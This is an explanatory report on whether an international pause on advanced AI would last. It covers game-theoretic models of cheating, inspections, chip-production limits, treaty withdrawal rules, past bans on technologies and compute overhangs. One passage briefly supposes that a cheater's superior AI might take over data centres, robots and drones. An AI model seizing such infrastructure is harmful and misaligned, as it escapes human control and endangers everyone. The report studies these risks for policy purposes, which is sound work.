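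Monitoring may also improve during the pause. *plan a by ai 2040*, a review of the scenario, highlights the possibility of reliable lie detectors for people. If these existed, officials who were secretly breaking the agreement would need an excuse to refuse a test.

In the model, a cheater wins once it passes the leader's frozen position, which may be too pessimistic. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader. But the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6. Cheating therefore gives the follower a decisive advantage only if it can turn its temporary lead into lasting power.

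Other simplifications could make the agreement look stronger or weaker than it would be. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, but in reality a false alarm could restart the race. The model also covers a single decision, whereas governments that expect to deal with each other for decades have more reason to keep their word. Even when the agreement can hold, both countries may race anyway, because each does best by racing if it expects the other to.

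The example is also not a direct test of Plan A, because Gan freezes AI at the point where it can automate machine learning engineering, a less advanced stage than the expert-level AI at which Plan A would pause. The length of the planned pause seems to matter less. In a version with slower AI development, the agreement lasted until month 19.1 whether the two countries had planned to pause for 36 months or 72. Planning a permanent pause would not, by itself, keep them in the agreement longer.

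The dates also depend on how dangerous governments think AI is. In Gan's simulation, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, double the risk used in the game. With the simulated risks, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather wait than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. If Gan instead assumes that full-speed AI development carries a 25% risk rather than 75%, the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement ends almost immediately.

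However, fear can also remove the temptation to cheat. If governments thought that a breakout by one country carried a 34% chance of catastrophe, instead of the 20% in the game, they would gain no more by cheating than by pausing. They would then need inspections only to reassure each other, not to prevent cheating. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A doubts this, arguing that more frightened countries would agree on a lower limit but each would still gain by secretly going a little beyond it. Another replied that countries sometimes honour their commitments even when they would gain by breaking them.

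### Freezing chip production or dismantling it

In Gan's model, catch-up time falls only because the follower's research capacity keeps growing. Without that growth, catch-up time would stay at its initial value, which in the main example is above the critical 6.89 months, so the agreement would not collapse for this reason.

Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold a year during the pause. This could happen under Plan A, which keeps adding data centres, but a ban on advanced AI would remove much of the reason to build them. By month 18.9, compute in the example has grown about ninefold. As a rough comparison, effective compute, which counts better public algorithms as extra chips, would take about seven years to grow that much at the rates used earlier to illustrate a ban on large training runs (1.15-fold a year from hardware and 1.2-fold from algorithms). At the slowest rates, for a ban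 that also suppressed research and chip progress, it would take about 32 years. Both estimates are probably too short, because slower growth during the breakout itself would also delay the follower. Even so, any steady growth would eventually use up the response window.

The simplest way to stop the growth is to cap chip production at the level needed to replace worn-out chips, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow. A participant in the same discussion suggested that the United States, its allies and China go much further by destroying many of their GPUs, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories, and by dispersing the engineers. The participant expected that if the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the supply chain and training leading models again would take 10–20 years, which would leave time to revive the deal.

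One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would increase the reward for cheating. Under Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would have little strategic value, because legal data centres would have far more. In a world that had dismantled its chip industry, nobody else would have close to that many. While governments argued for years about how to restart AI development, the project could make its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and come close to automating AI research. The author did not think it obvious which effect would be larger.

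In Gan's model, if dismantling the industry raised the payoff of a successful breakout from 3.2 to 4.0 and changed nothing else, the critical response window would rise from 6.89 to about 12.5 months, and the agreement in the main example could never start. Dismantling would also remove the threat to restart, since a country with no chips or factories cannot resume AI development within a few months of discovering that another has cheated. It would have to rely on sabotage or military strikes instead.

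The participant who made the proposal thought that such strikes would work. Governments willing to blow up their own chipmaking machines would bomb a secret data centre if they found one, and the participant put the chance that spies would find it above 70%. Knowing this, neither great power would try to build one. Hidden GPUs also wear out, perhaps after about five years of use, and the project could not buy replacements. If a cheater did build superior AI, there would be few other data centres, robots or drones for it to take over, unlike under Plan A. The AI would first have to build them, and others would probably notice.

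These replies are stronger against a slow project than a fast one. If the hidden chips last five years and the project needs fifteen, it fails. If it needs only three, perhaps because it already has the methods, others must find it within that time. A freeze that lets both countries keep monitored chips avoids much of this problem. It stops compute from growing but doesn't make a hidden stock uniquely valuable, and it lets either country restart if the other cheats. But the same chips would let both countries race as soon as the agreement ended.

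### Leaving the agreement

By month 24 in Gan's example, a country that pays for adequate inspections gets 0.699 from the pause, compared with 1.0 from a race. At that point it would be better off leaving openly, so it does not need to cheat. The rules for leaving therefore affect whether an agreement ends with a warning or a secret programme.

Finke compared the exit rules of earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of the treaties had a test for whether it had achieved its purpose and should end. The rules mainly set out how a single state could leave. Several of the arms treaties let a state withdraw, with between three months' and a year's notice, if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

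For an agreement on AI, Finke recommends a similar clause with four months' notice. He imagines a state outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre to house the chips. Members must be able to leave before that state overtakes them. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. Finke assumes that construction times will not change, but he notes that they could fall if it becomes easier to build the smallest data centre that the agreement restricts. Falling costs could also shorten them, because an outsider would need fewer chips and a smaller building to reach the same capability. Members would then need a shorter notice period.

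MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, requires a year's notice and makes a state give up its large clusters before leaving. Finke wants members to be able to respond quickly to an outsider, while MIRI wants to prevent a member from using withdrawal as the first step of a breakout. A short notice period makes it safer to join if outsiders are catching up, but it also makes it easier for a major power to quit. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building advanced AI. He points to disputes over past withdrawals, such as North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which many members do not recognise.

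Relinquishment restricts exit the most. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states normally cannot withdraw from a treaty with no withdrawal clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke rates agreements with no condition for relaxing them as poor at preserving sovereignty, which he thinks makes violations more likely. The lack of a legal exit is therefore particularly risky when violations are hard to detect. A state that gives notice of withdrawal is certain to alert its rivals, but at the minimum level of monitoring in Gan's example, a state that cheats has a 68% chance of escaping detection until it is too late.

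Finke notes that companies expecting an agreement to lapse on a fixed date could spend its last years preparing to race. He recommends a five-year term in which a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If the members could not agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Unlike a permanent ban, an agreement with an end date has some protection against cheating in its final months. A breakout cannot succeed when the time left before the restart is shorter than the time a cheater needs to catch up.

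A permanent ban may also be worth less to its members than a temporary pause. In Gan's game, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, of which 1.8 comes from its half-share of strategic control. A government content with today's balance of power might still count that share under a permanent ban. But a government that expected control to come from advanced AI would lose it, and its payoff would fall to 0.7, less than it gets from racing. With the other numbers unchanged, such a government would prefer the ban only if it believed a race carried at least a 50% chance of catastrophe. It would be tempted to cheat unless it put the chance of catastrophe from its own secret breakout at 70% or more, compared with 34% for a temporary pause.

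## How earlier bans held up when the banned technology became cheaper

Nobody has yet enforced a ban on advanced AI, so forecasts of how long one would last rely on trends and models. But governments and scientists have banned other technologies, and some of those became cheaper or more tempting while they were banned. Finke sees AI as combining features of several earlier cases: it might kill everyone, as nuclear and biological weapons might, and limiting it could sacrifice short-term economic gains, as environmental rules can.

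### Heritable gene editing

A person who grows from a gene-edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes making such heritable edits for clinical purposes as a line that almost everyone thought nobody should cross. The ban consists of national laws and a norm among scientists, with no global treaty.

CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that researchers introduced in 2012, made the norm much easier to break. Earlier tools needed a custom-built protein for each target, which could cost thousands of dollars. With CRISPR, a researcher changes only a short piece of RNA, and the materials can cost less than a hundred dollars. Thousands of laboratories could soon edit an embryo, though producing a child also required a fertility clinic and willing parents.

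According to *Genome Editing in Medicine*, scientists proposed a moratorium on embryo-editing experiments in 2015, but one group after another published such experiments anyway. After that, the norm still ruled out starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but it no longer ruled out editing embryos in the laboratory.

The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui broke this narrower norm in 2018. He edited embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV, and three were born, according to *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*. The public learned of the project around the time he announced it, more than a year after he began recruiting couples. China imprisoned him for three years and also jailed two of his associates.

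Scientists condemned him but disagreed about what to do next. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the organisers of a summit held that month, who thought clinical trials were too risky but wanted to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards them. Other leading scientists called for a moratorium. By 2024, an ethicist had argued in *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos* that the conditions others had proposed for future trials were too strict.

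Companies are now challenging the norm against editing embryos for pregnancies. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three start-ups that considered doing this. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that the new company was testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. The work is at a very early stage, and using edited embryos to create babies is still illegal in the United States.

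The three children remain the only publicly known births of this kind, so the norm has held for the eight years since the violation. But CRISPR has only made the procedure cheap, and the norm's hardest test would come if it also became safe. Dir.bg's *Бившата жена на създателя на първите ГМО бебета започва бизнес* reports Tie's claim that the main obstacle is now regulatory approval and no longer technology, but also scientists' warnings of unexpected mutations and damaged chromosomes. As long as editing is this risky, few parents or doctors have much reason to want it.

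### Uranium enrichment

To make a bomb from uranium, a state must enrich it, raising the share of one rare form of the metal from under 1% to around 90%. The first enrichment plants forced uranium gas through porous barriers and were among the largest industrial sites in the world. Gas centrifuges, which separate out the rare form by spinning the gas at high speed, made enrichment both cheaper and easier to hide. They need about one-fiftieth of the electricity and fit into buildings that can pass for ordinary factories.

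The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets its members enrich uranium for power stations but forbids all but five of them to have nuclear weapons. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took designs for uranium centrifuges home to Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. His network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, which had joined or soon would. Iran made its first purchase in 1987, but the public learned of its main enrichment plant only in 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed it. Intelligence agencies already knew of the network, and in 2003 they intercepted centrifuge parts being shipped to Libya.

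Few states have built nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Five states had tested them by then, and Israel had probably built its first in 1967. Nine states have them today, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, which built theirs later. South Africa also built six bombs but then dismantled them. Of the four states that built bombs after 1968, only Pakistan used centrifuges to make the material for its first one.

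Many more countries could have built nuclear weapons than did. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, cited estimates that at least 40 countries knew how to make them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lasted mainly because most of these countries did not want to build them. Many had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and an open attempt would have brought sanctions or military attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

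Finke argues that fear of nuclear war also led states to accept inspections that they might otherwise have considered too expensive or an affront to their sovereignty. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. If governments came to fear superintelligence as much, they might accept similar inspections. But a small group might eventually train a forbidden AI model that anyone could copy, whereas a centrifuge plant still takes a state's resources and years of work, and nobody can copy enriched uranium.

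### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued for years about whether to believe them. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

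This precedent is a reason not to rely on whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project quickly. Scher and colleagues plan to find small sites through interviews and informants, but a small project has far fewer people who might talk. MIRI's draft treaty would at least provide inspectors to follow up on a tip.

The Biological Weapons Convention survived the violation, and nearly every state still belongs to it. None openly claims a right to biological weapons, but it is much harder to know whether they all comply. The United States has accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes, which both deny. A ban without inspections can appear to be working because violations go undetected.

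Meanwhile, the price of one important ingredient, synthetic DNA, has fallen from several dollars per letter in the early 2000s to less than ten cents today. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported that they had made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who could do something similar, but there are certainly more of them than in 1975.

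No known attack has used a virus made from purchased DNA. Someone who buys DNA still needs to know how to grow a pathogen, keep it alive and spread it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s failed. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came, according to the FBI, from a scientist at an army laboratory. The need for practical skill has so far protected the world even after materials became cheap. The same may be true of AI for a time, since large training runs also require know-how that companies do not publish, but someone who downloads a finished model does not need that know-how.

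### CFC-11

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam, among other things. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010. By then the technology for making it was old and simple, and some producers made it illegally. The treaty's technical panel thinks it likely that they used either existing large chemical plants or tiny ones with minimal equipment (TEAP 2019).

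Illegal production seems to have grown when the legal alternative became less attractive, without any breakthrough that made CFC-11 cheaper. Many foam makers had switched to HCFC-141b, a gas that also harms ozone, but less. Countries began phasing out HCFC-141b in 2013, and it became scarcer and more expensive. Switching back was technically easy. A company representative told undercover investigators that HCFC-141b cost $150 a tonne more than CFC-11, according to Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers* (2018). TEAP saw CFC-11 on offer for $2,200 a tonne. If these prices are typical, companies broke the international ban to save about 6% on one ingredient.

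The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, obtained evidence about CFC-11 use from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces. Traders told the EIA that most of the country's foam industry used CFC-11, and the group estimated that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized firms could have switched to it.

Scientists discovered the violation by measuring the air. The calculation is simple in outline:

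yearly emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed naturally each year

Scientists can work out how much CFC-11 the world is emitting even if nobody reports it, because the gas breaks down slowly and at a fairly well-known rate. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) reports that CFC-11 levels measured at 13 remote sites were still falling, but too slowly. Average emissions had risen from about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 70,000 in 2014–2018. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the rise to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

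Undisclosed production still went on for about a decade before scientists announced the unexpected emissions in 2018. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11* dates the start of this production to around 2007 and estimates it at 10,000–40,000 tonnes a year up to 2012 and 40,000–70,000 tonnes a year in 2013–2018. By 2019 illegal producers had made an estimated 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes, roughly what the world made legally in one or two years at the peak. Customs officers had found no evidence of significant smuggling, and the treaty's compliance system missed the production for years, as EIA's *Chemical Nightmare* (2022) points out.

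Emissions fell quickly once the violation was public, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019. VASA's *Crackdown on illegal CFCs* quotes a Chinese official as saying that authorities had investigated 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in samples from ten. That is far fewer than EIA's interviews suggest, perhaps because companies had stopped by the time inspectors arrived. The crackdown may not explain the whole decline, since NOAA's evidence suggests that production in eastern China began falling in 2017 or 2018. Eastern China also accounted for only about 60% of the global drop, and nobody has identified where the rest came from.

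Penalties in at least one case were light. EIA's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases* describes a company that paid a fine of 700,000 yuan and lost another 1.4 million in profits. Suppose that the 1.4 million was everything it had gained by cheating, and let *q* be the chance of getting caught. A company in the same position could expect to gain

(1 − *q*) × 1.4 million − *q* × 0.7 million yuan

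which is more than zero unless *q* is at least two-thirds. Ordinary fines of this size deter cheating only if the authorities catch most cheats.

Air measurements have since revealed other problems. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Some industrial uses of that chemical remain legal, so this does not prove that anyone is still making CFC-11. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* found that emissions of another gas, HFC-23, were also higher than promised, although eastern China's fell by 30% between 2018 and 2023. The ban on CFC-11 has held, and the ozone layer will recover only slightly later than it otherwise would have.

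### Why these bans survived their violations

None of the four bans collapsed because the technology became cheaper. But they had advantages that a ban on AI might lack. The table compares the bans on three of these: whether one violation would defeat the ban's purpose, whether people have a good legal alternative, and how much violators stand to gain.

| Ban | Time from violation to public exposure | Would one successful violation defeat its purpose? | Legal alternative | Gain from violating |
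|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritable gene editing | Over a year | No | Screening embryos for disease | Small while editing is unsafe |
| Nuclear weapons from enriched uranium | About 15 years for Iran | No, but each new nuclear state adds danger | Protection by an ally | Large for a threatened state |
| Biological weapons | Up to 17 years | No, unless someone released a contagious agent | Other weapons | Small for most states |
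| CFC-11 | About 11 years | No | Other foam gases | A small saving per tonne |
| Superintelligence | Unknown | Probably, if it is as dangerous as supporters of a ban fear | Existing and specialised AI | Potentially enormous |

The damage from CFC-11 depends on the total quantity emitted, so the Montreal Protocol could still achieve most of its purpose despite a decade of cheating. NOAA expects the cheating to raise ozone-depleting chlorine in the atmosphere by less than 2.5%. If supporters of a ban on superintelligence are right, a single violation could defeat the ban's purpose by producing one uncontrollable system. In that respect, the ban resembles one on releasing a contagious pathogen. A violation that produced a system only slightly better than the best ones allowed may be more like a violation of a nuclear treaty. It would make the world more dangerous, but other countries could adapt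 and keep the remaining restrictions.

A ban on AI would leave people with a reasonably good alternative, at least at first. They could keep using existing models, which would become cheaper to run, and develop specialised systems for medicine or science. But tightening the ban could weaken that alternative. Each time regulators lowered a compute threshold to keep up with better methods, some legal projects would become illegal. Companies that had accepted the original ban might then have more reason to break it, as foam makers did when governments began restricting the substitute.

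The temptation to violate a ban depends mostly on how the gain compares with the risk of getting caught. A 6% saving was enough to tempt foam makers who expected no inspection, yet most states that could have built a nuclear bomb were not tempted to. Forbidden AI might offer companies and governments far more than either, though people who believe it would kill them have nothing to gain from building it. Biological weapons became easier to give up partly because generals doubted their usefulness, and a ban on AI would similarly depend on how many of the people who could build it expected to benefit.

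Most violators also needed more than the technology that had become cheaper. Someone using CRISPR still needed a clinic, someone buying cheap DNA still needed the skill to use it, and a state with centrifuges still had to design a warhead. These obstacles helped the bans last longer. With AI, by contrast, better algorithms and cheaper chips directly reduce the main cost.

Such long delays in exposing violations would be disastrous for an AI treaty. In Gan's main example, the follower needs only 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused, and the public took longer than that to learn of each of these violations. The comparison is harsh, because intelligence agencies sometimes knew earlier and none of these bans had inspectors watching every important site, as MIRI's treaty would. But an AI treaty would still have to detect violations much faster than earlier bans did.

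A ban on advanced AI would also lack the main advantage of the Montreal Protocol. Monitors can measure total CFC-11 cheating without finding a single factory, because a thousand small plants put as much gas into the air as one large plant with the same output. No similar measurement exists for AI, and the computing for a large training run would hardly stand out if it were spread over a thousand ordinary buildings.

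### Bans missing from the list

Lists of past bans like these favour the ones that survived, which makes them weaker evidence that a halt on AI would last. A ban that collapses within a few years leaves little to study, and people may later remember it only as a failed proposal. For example, gene editing looks like a case of lasting restraint if the 2015 moratorium on editing embryos in the laboratory is left out. Scientists seem to have abandoned that ban on research while keeping the later norm against starting pregnancies with edited embryos. The difference matters for AI because Scher and colleagues think a ban on large training runs would eventually fail without restrictions on research.

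Other bans failed as soon as countries had a strong reason to break them. In 1899, several European powers promised not to use shells that spread poison gas, but by 1915 they were using gas in war. Of the eight agreements that Finke selected as comparable to one on AI, three have ended: the Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. Scientists lifted some moratoriums on purpose. For example, safety rules replaced the 1974 pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments within about two years. Someone who wants a conditional halt on AI would consider that outcome a success, though it would be a failure for someone who wants to give up the technology permanently.

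The bias can be large. Suppose governments tried 20 bans and 15 collapsed early. If writers remembered all five survivors but only one failure, bans would seem to last 83% of the time, when the true figure was 25%. Undiscovered violations would make the record look even better.

A smaller bias works in the other direction. When a ban succeeds, nobody learns how useful the forbidden technology would have become, so people may later underestimate how hard it was to give up. Heritable gene editing, for example, might seem far more valuable today if thousands of clinics had spent years improving it.

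The surviving bans are also young. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and the worldwide ban on CFC-11 production since 2010, and cheap gene editing has existed for only 14 years. Their survival is better evidence that a ban on advanced AI could last for decades than that it could be permanent.

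## What an overhang is, and how large a halt would make it

Many critics of a halt expect that if a ban on advanced AI ended after ten or fifty years, the overhang would produce a sudden leap in capability. Its size would depend on what accumulated during the halt and how quickly developers could use it.

### Where the term comes from

Bostrom discussed overhangs in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), when hardly anyone was proposing a pause. He wanted to know how fast an AI would improve once it was about as capable as a person, and expressed the answer as a fraction:

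rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that people or machines put into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang lowers recalcitrance because the system can draw on resources that already exist. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, gives hardware and written content as examples. A project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more computers, and a clever AI might quickly read the whole internet and become much better.

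AI projects had not used up either overhang when *Superintelligence 6* was discussed, though one participant objected that they probably had. Companies later increased the compute of their largest training runs enormously and trained language models on much of the public web. They did this over about a decade, so an overhang does not have to cause a sudden leap.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses "hardware overhang" to mean a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. People could then soon run many copies of the first such system. If someone developed the software while hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would remain rare for a time.

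An overhang of that kind can arise without any halt. The meaning shifted in 2023, when people began to argue about pausing AI. In February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a smaller compute overhang as one reason to prefer reaching AGI sooner. In March, thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Critics answered that chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI would then advance in one big jump instead of gradually. Since then, "overhang" has often meant the gap a halt opens between the AI developers have built and the AI they could build if the law let them.

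### What would accumulate

The computing power available for training can grow during a halt because chips get cheaper or because there are more of them. Data centres that run permitted AI could eventually hold far more chips than any training run used before the halt, and their owners could switch many of them to training once it became legal. A ban that capped chip production would mostly prevent this build-up, but it would have less effect on price if ordinary processors kept improving.

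Some of the hardware overhang exists already. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, estimates that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 GPUs for training but can run on about eight. The training cluster could therefore run about 1,250 copies. The gap grows with model size. By the same reader's rule of thumb, a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. If the stock of chips kept growing during a halt, whoever built the first forbidden model could run many more copies of it.

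An algorithm can go unused because nobody has discovered it yet, or because a halt makes it illegal to use in a large training run. *Computing Overhang*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the first case, in which a new method suddenly makes far better use of computers that people already own. This can happen with or without a halt. In the second case, known methods would accumulate under a ban that limited training but left research alone.

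A halt might even lead to discoveries that would not otherwise be made. Another reader of Stein-Perlman's post argued that developers expect to get twice as much compute, so they look for methods that use it well. If they expected no more compute, they might look for fundamentally more efficient methods, some of which might also work well in large runs. Stein-Perlman was sceptical, because companies already have strong reasons to look for such methods.

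A defector can immediately use whatever law-abiding developers leave unused. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms kept improving about threefold a year, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would match the leader in a little over two years. He expects progress to be slower during a pause, but he counts overhangs among the ways restraint could do harm.

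Money is the least predictable of these resources. Investors may lose interest during a long halt, in which case the first training runs afterward would be smaller than the last ones before it. But a government that feared a rival could find a huge budget within months, even if it had saved nothing.

Reed, summarising an interview about pausing AI, describes a different kind of overhang, a "product overhang", meaning all the uses of existing models that people have not yet adopted. This overhang would make a halt easier to live with, because society could spend years learning to use those models.

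### Whether progress would resume or catch up

Stein-Perlman measures an overhang by how far leading developers could quickly scale up training compute if they wanted to and were allowed to. He thinks a limit on training compute leads to unusually rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and progress then returns most of the way to where it would have been.

Stein-Perlman contrasts two simplified models of what follows a halt. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, so a ten-year halt leaves AI ten years behind for good. In the second, developers quickly catch up with an underlying curve that kept rising during the halt, so there is no lasting delay. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where. If a leading company pauses alone for six months, it loses six months of its lead under the first model but little under the second.

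He suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if it had been trained in 2018 with the same compute. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a FLOP became 243 times as useful over five years, so GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have achieved in 2018 only what about 8 × 10²² FLOP achieved in 2023. The closer the 2018 model would have come to the real GPT-4, the more computation matters by itself, and the more developers could gain from hardware that improved during a halt. Researchers could test this by training a large model today with 2018 methods, much as Gundlach and colleagues did with small models.

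He also asks whether a company could jump straight to a run hundreds of times larger than any before it without wasting most of the compute. He expects a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better if the same company had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. If developers need such intermediate steps, they cannot fully catch up with money and chips alone.

New companies provide some evidence that developers can catch up quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and within about two years it had a model close to the frontier. However, it hired people from established laboratories. It could also learn from what its rivals were doing, but after a worldwide halt there would be nobody ahead to learn from.

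A halt would also interrupt the ways AI progress leads to further progress. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, speed up programming, and produce data about how people use them. Stein-Perlman concludes that these feedback loops make it less realistic that AI would fully catch up after a halt, although he notes that without a halt, frightening capabilities could also have led people to slow down.

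How the halt ends matters at least as much. A limit could expire on a fixed date, or a court could strike it down. A government could repeal it because attitudes had changed or a rival had made an alarming breakthrough. Stein-Perlman considers a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable, and advises governments to plan what will replace the limit. If they raised it gradually, developers could not use the whole overhang at once. Carlsmith similarly prefers approving each new stage of development separately to a single pause that ends all at once. A permanent ban has no such plan, so if it ends, it is more likely to collapse suddenly than to be relaxed in an orderly way.

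### How large the overhang would be after ten years

A simple calculation can place a halt between the two models. Its inputs are illustrative. Suppose a halt lasts *T* years, with *h* and *a* again standing for the yearly gains in price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose also that effective compute in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of *g* each year before the halt. A developer who restarts with the same budget as before can then make up

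*T* × ln(*h* × *a*) ÷ ln(*g*) years of ordinary progress.

With *h* = 1.3 and *a* = 1.2, the effective compute a dollar buys grows 1.56-fold each year, or about 85-fold over ten years. If training compute was growing fivefold a year before the halt and algorithmic efficiency threefold, *g* is 15, and an 85-fold increase equals only about 1.6 years of progress at the pre-halt rate. Each year of the halt adds about two months of such progress to the overhang. AI would be roughly 8.4 years behind the old trend, which is much closer to the model in which progress merely resumes.

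The overhang is small because much of the earlier growth came from rising budgets. If hardware price-performance improved 1.4-fold a year, spending on the largest runs had to grow about 3.6-fold a year for their compute to grow fivefold. On a log scale, bigger budgets then account for 47% of the growth in effective compute, better algorithms for 41% and cheaper hardware for 12%. A halt that freezes budgets and slows research but lets hardware improve mainly preserves the growth from cheaper hardware, which is the smallest of the three.

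The table varies the assumptions, keeping *g* at 15.

| Halt | Increase in effective compute at restart | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years; ban on large runs, research and chip progress (*h* = 1.05, *a* = 1.02) | 2-fold | 0.3 |
| 10 years; ban on large runs, slower chip progress (*h* = 1.15, *a* = 1.2) | 25-fold | 1.2 |
| 10 years; main example (*h* = 1.3, *a* = 1.2) | 85-fold | 1.6 |
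| Main example, with a restart budget 100 times larger | 8,500-fold | 3.3 |
| 10 years; chips and algorithms improve as before (*h* = 1.4, *a* = 3) | 1.7 million-fold | 5.3 |
| The same, with a restart budget 100 times larger | 170 million-fold | 7.0 |
| 50 years at the main example's rates | 4.5 billion-fold | 8.2 |

The rate of algorithmic progress makes the biggest difference among the ten-year halts. A ban that covered only the largest training runs and somehow didn't slow research would store more than three times as many years of progress as the main example. A much larger budget also matters, and it could come from requisitioning data centres instead of buying chips. Even so, full catch-up after ten years is out of reach because it would take a budget about 340,000 times larger. A $1 billion training run would become a $340 trillion one, nearly three times what the world produces in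 a year.

That figure also means that the old trend could not have continued for ten years even without a halt. If spending had stopped growing anyway, *g* would have fallen to 4.2, and the 85-fold overhang would equal 3.1 years of progress at that slower rate. The same overhang therefore represents more years of progress if AI was about to slow down anyway.

The restart would be more sudden if developers used up the overhang quickly. If they used up the 85-fold increase in one year while also progressing at the normal pace, they would make 2.6 years of progress in that year. If they took three years instead, progress would be about one and a half times as fast as before the halt.

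The formula treats all effective compute as equally useful, so its estimate could be too high or too low. Methods that researchers develop in small experiments may fail in large runs, which would shrink the overhang. But the first large runs after a halt might reveal several improvements that no small experiment could have found, and progress would then stay unusually fast for a while.

### Whether other technologies have had overhangs

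In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger found no examples of overhang. He examined several hundred graphs, drawn from a database of 135 cost and production histories and from 21 case studies of technologies that might have made sudden leaps. He looked for a steady trend, a pause, and a rapid return to the trend. When a graph had that shape, he checked whether an outside event had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later made fully legal again.

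The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939, and apart from a new record in 1947 there was little progress until 1963. During that time, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them more easily after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast progress followed. But the record never quite returned to its old trend, and it soon stalled again. Heninger adds that few people put much money into record attempts. If the record had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine to a car earlier, which would have made progress smoother.

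The graph for optical fibre fits the expected shape better, but nobody had stopped its development. The fourth generation needed three changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed only one, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, as physicists replaced old designs that had reached their limits.

Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, is an example of a ban that the government reversed. Industry became more efficient during those years and other countries kept making alcohol, so producers might have restarted with much lower costs. Heninger could not find cost data to settle this, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sharp fall in price.

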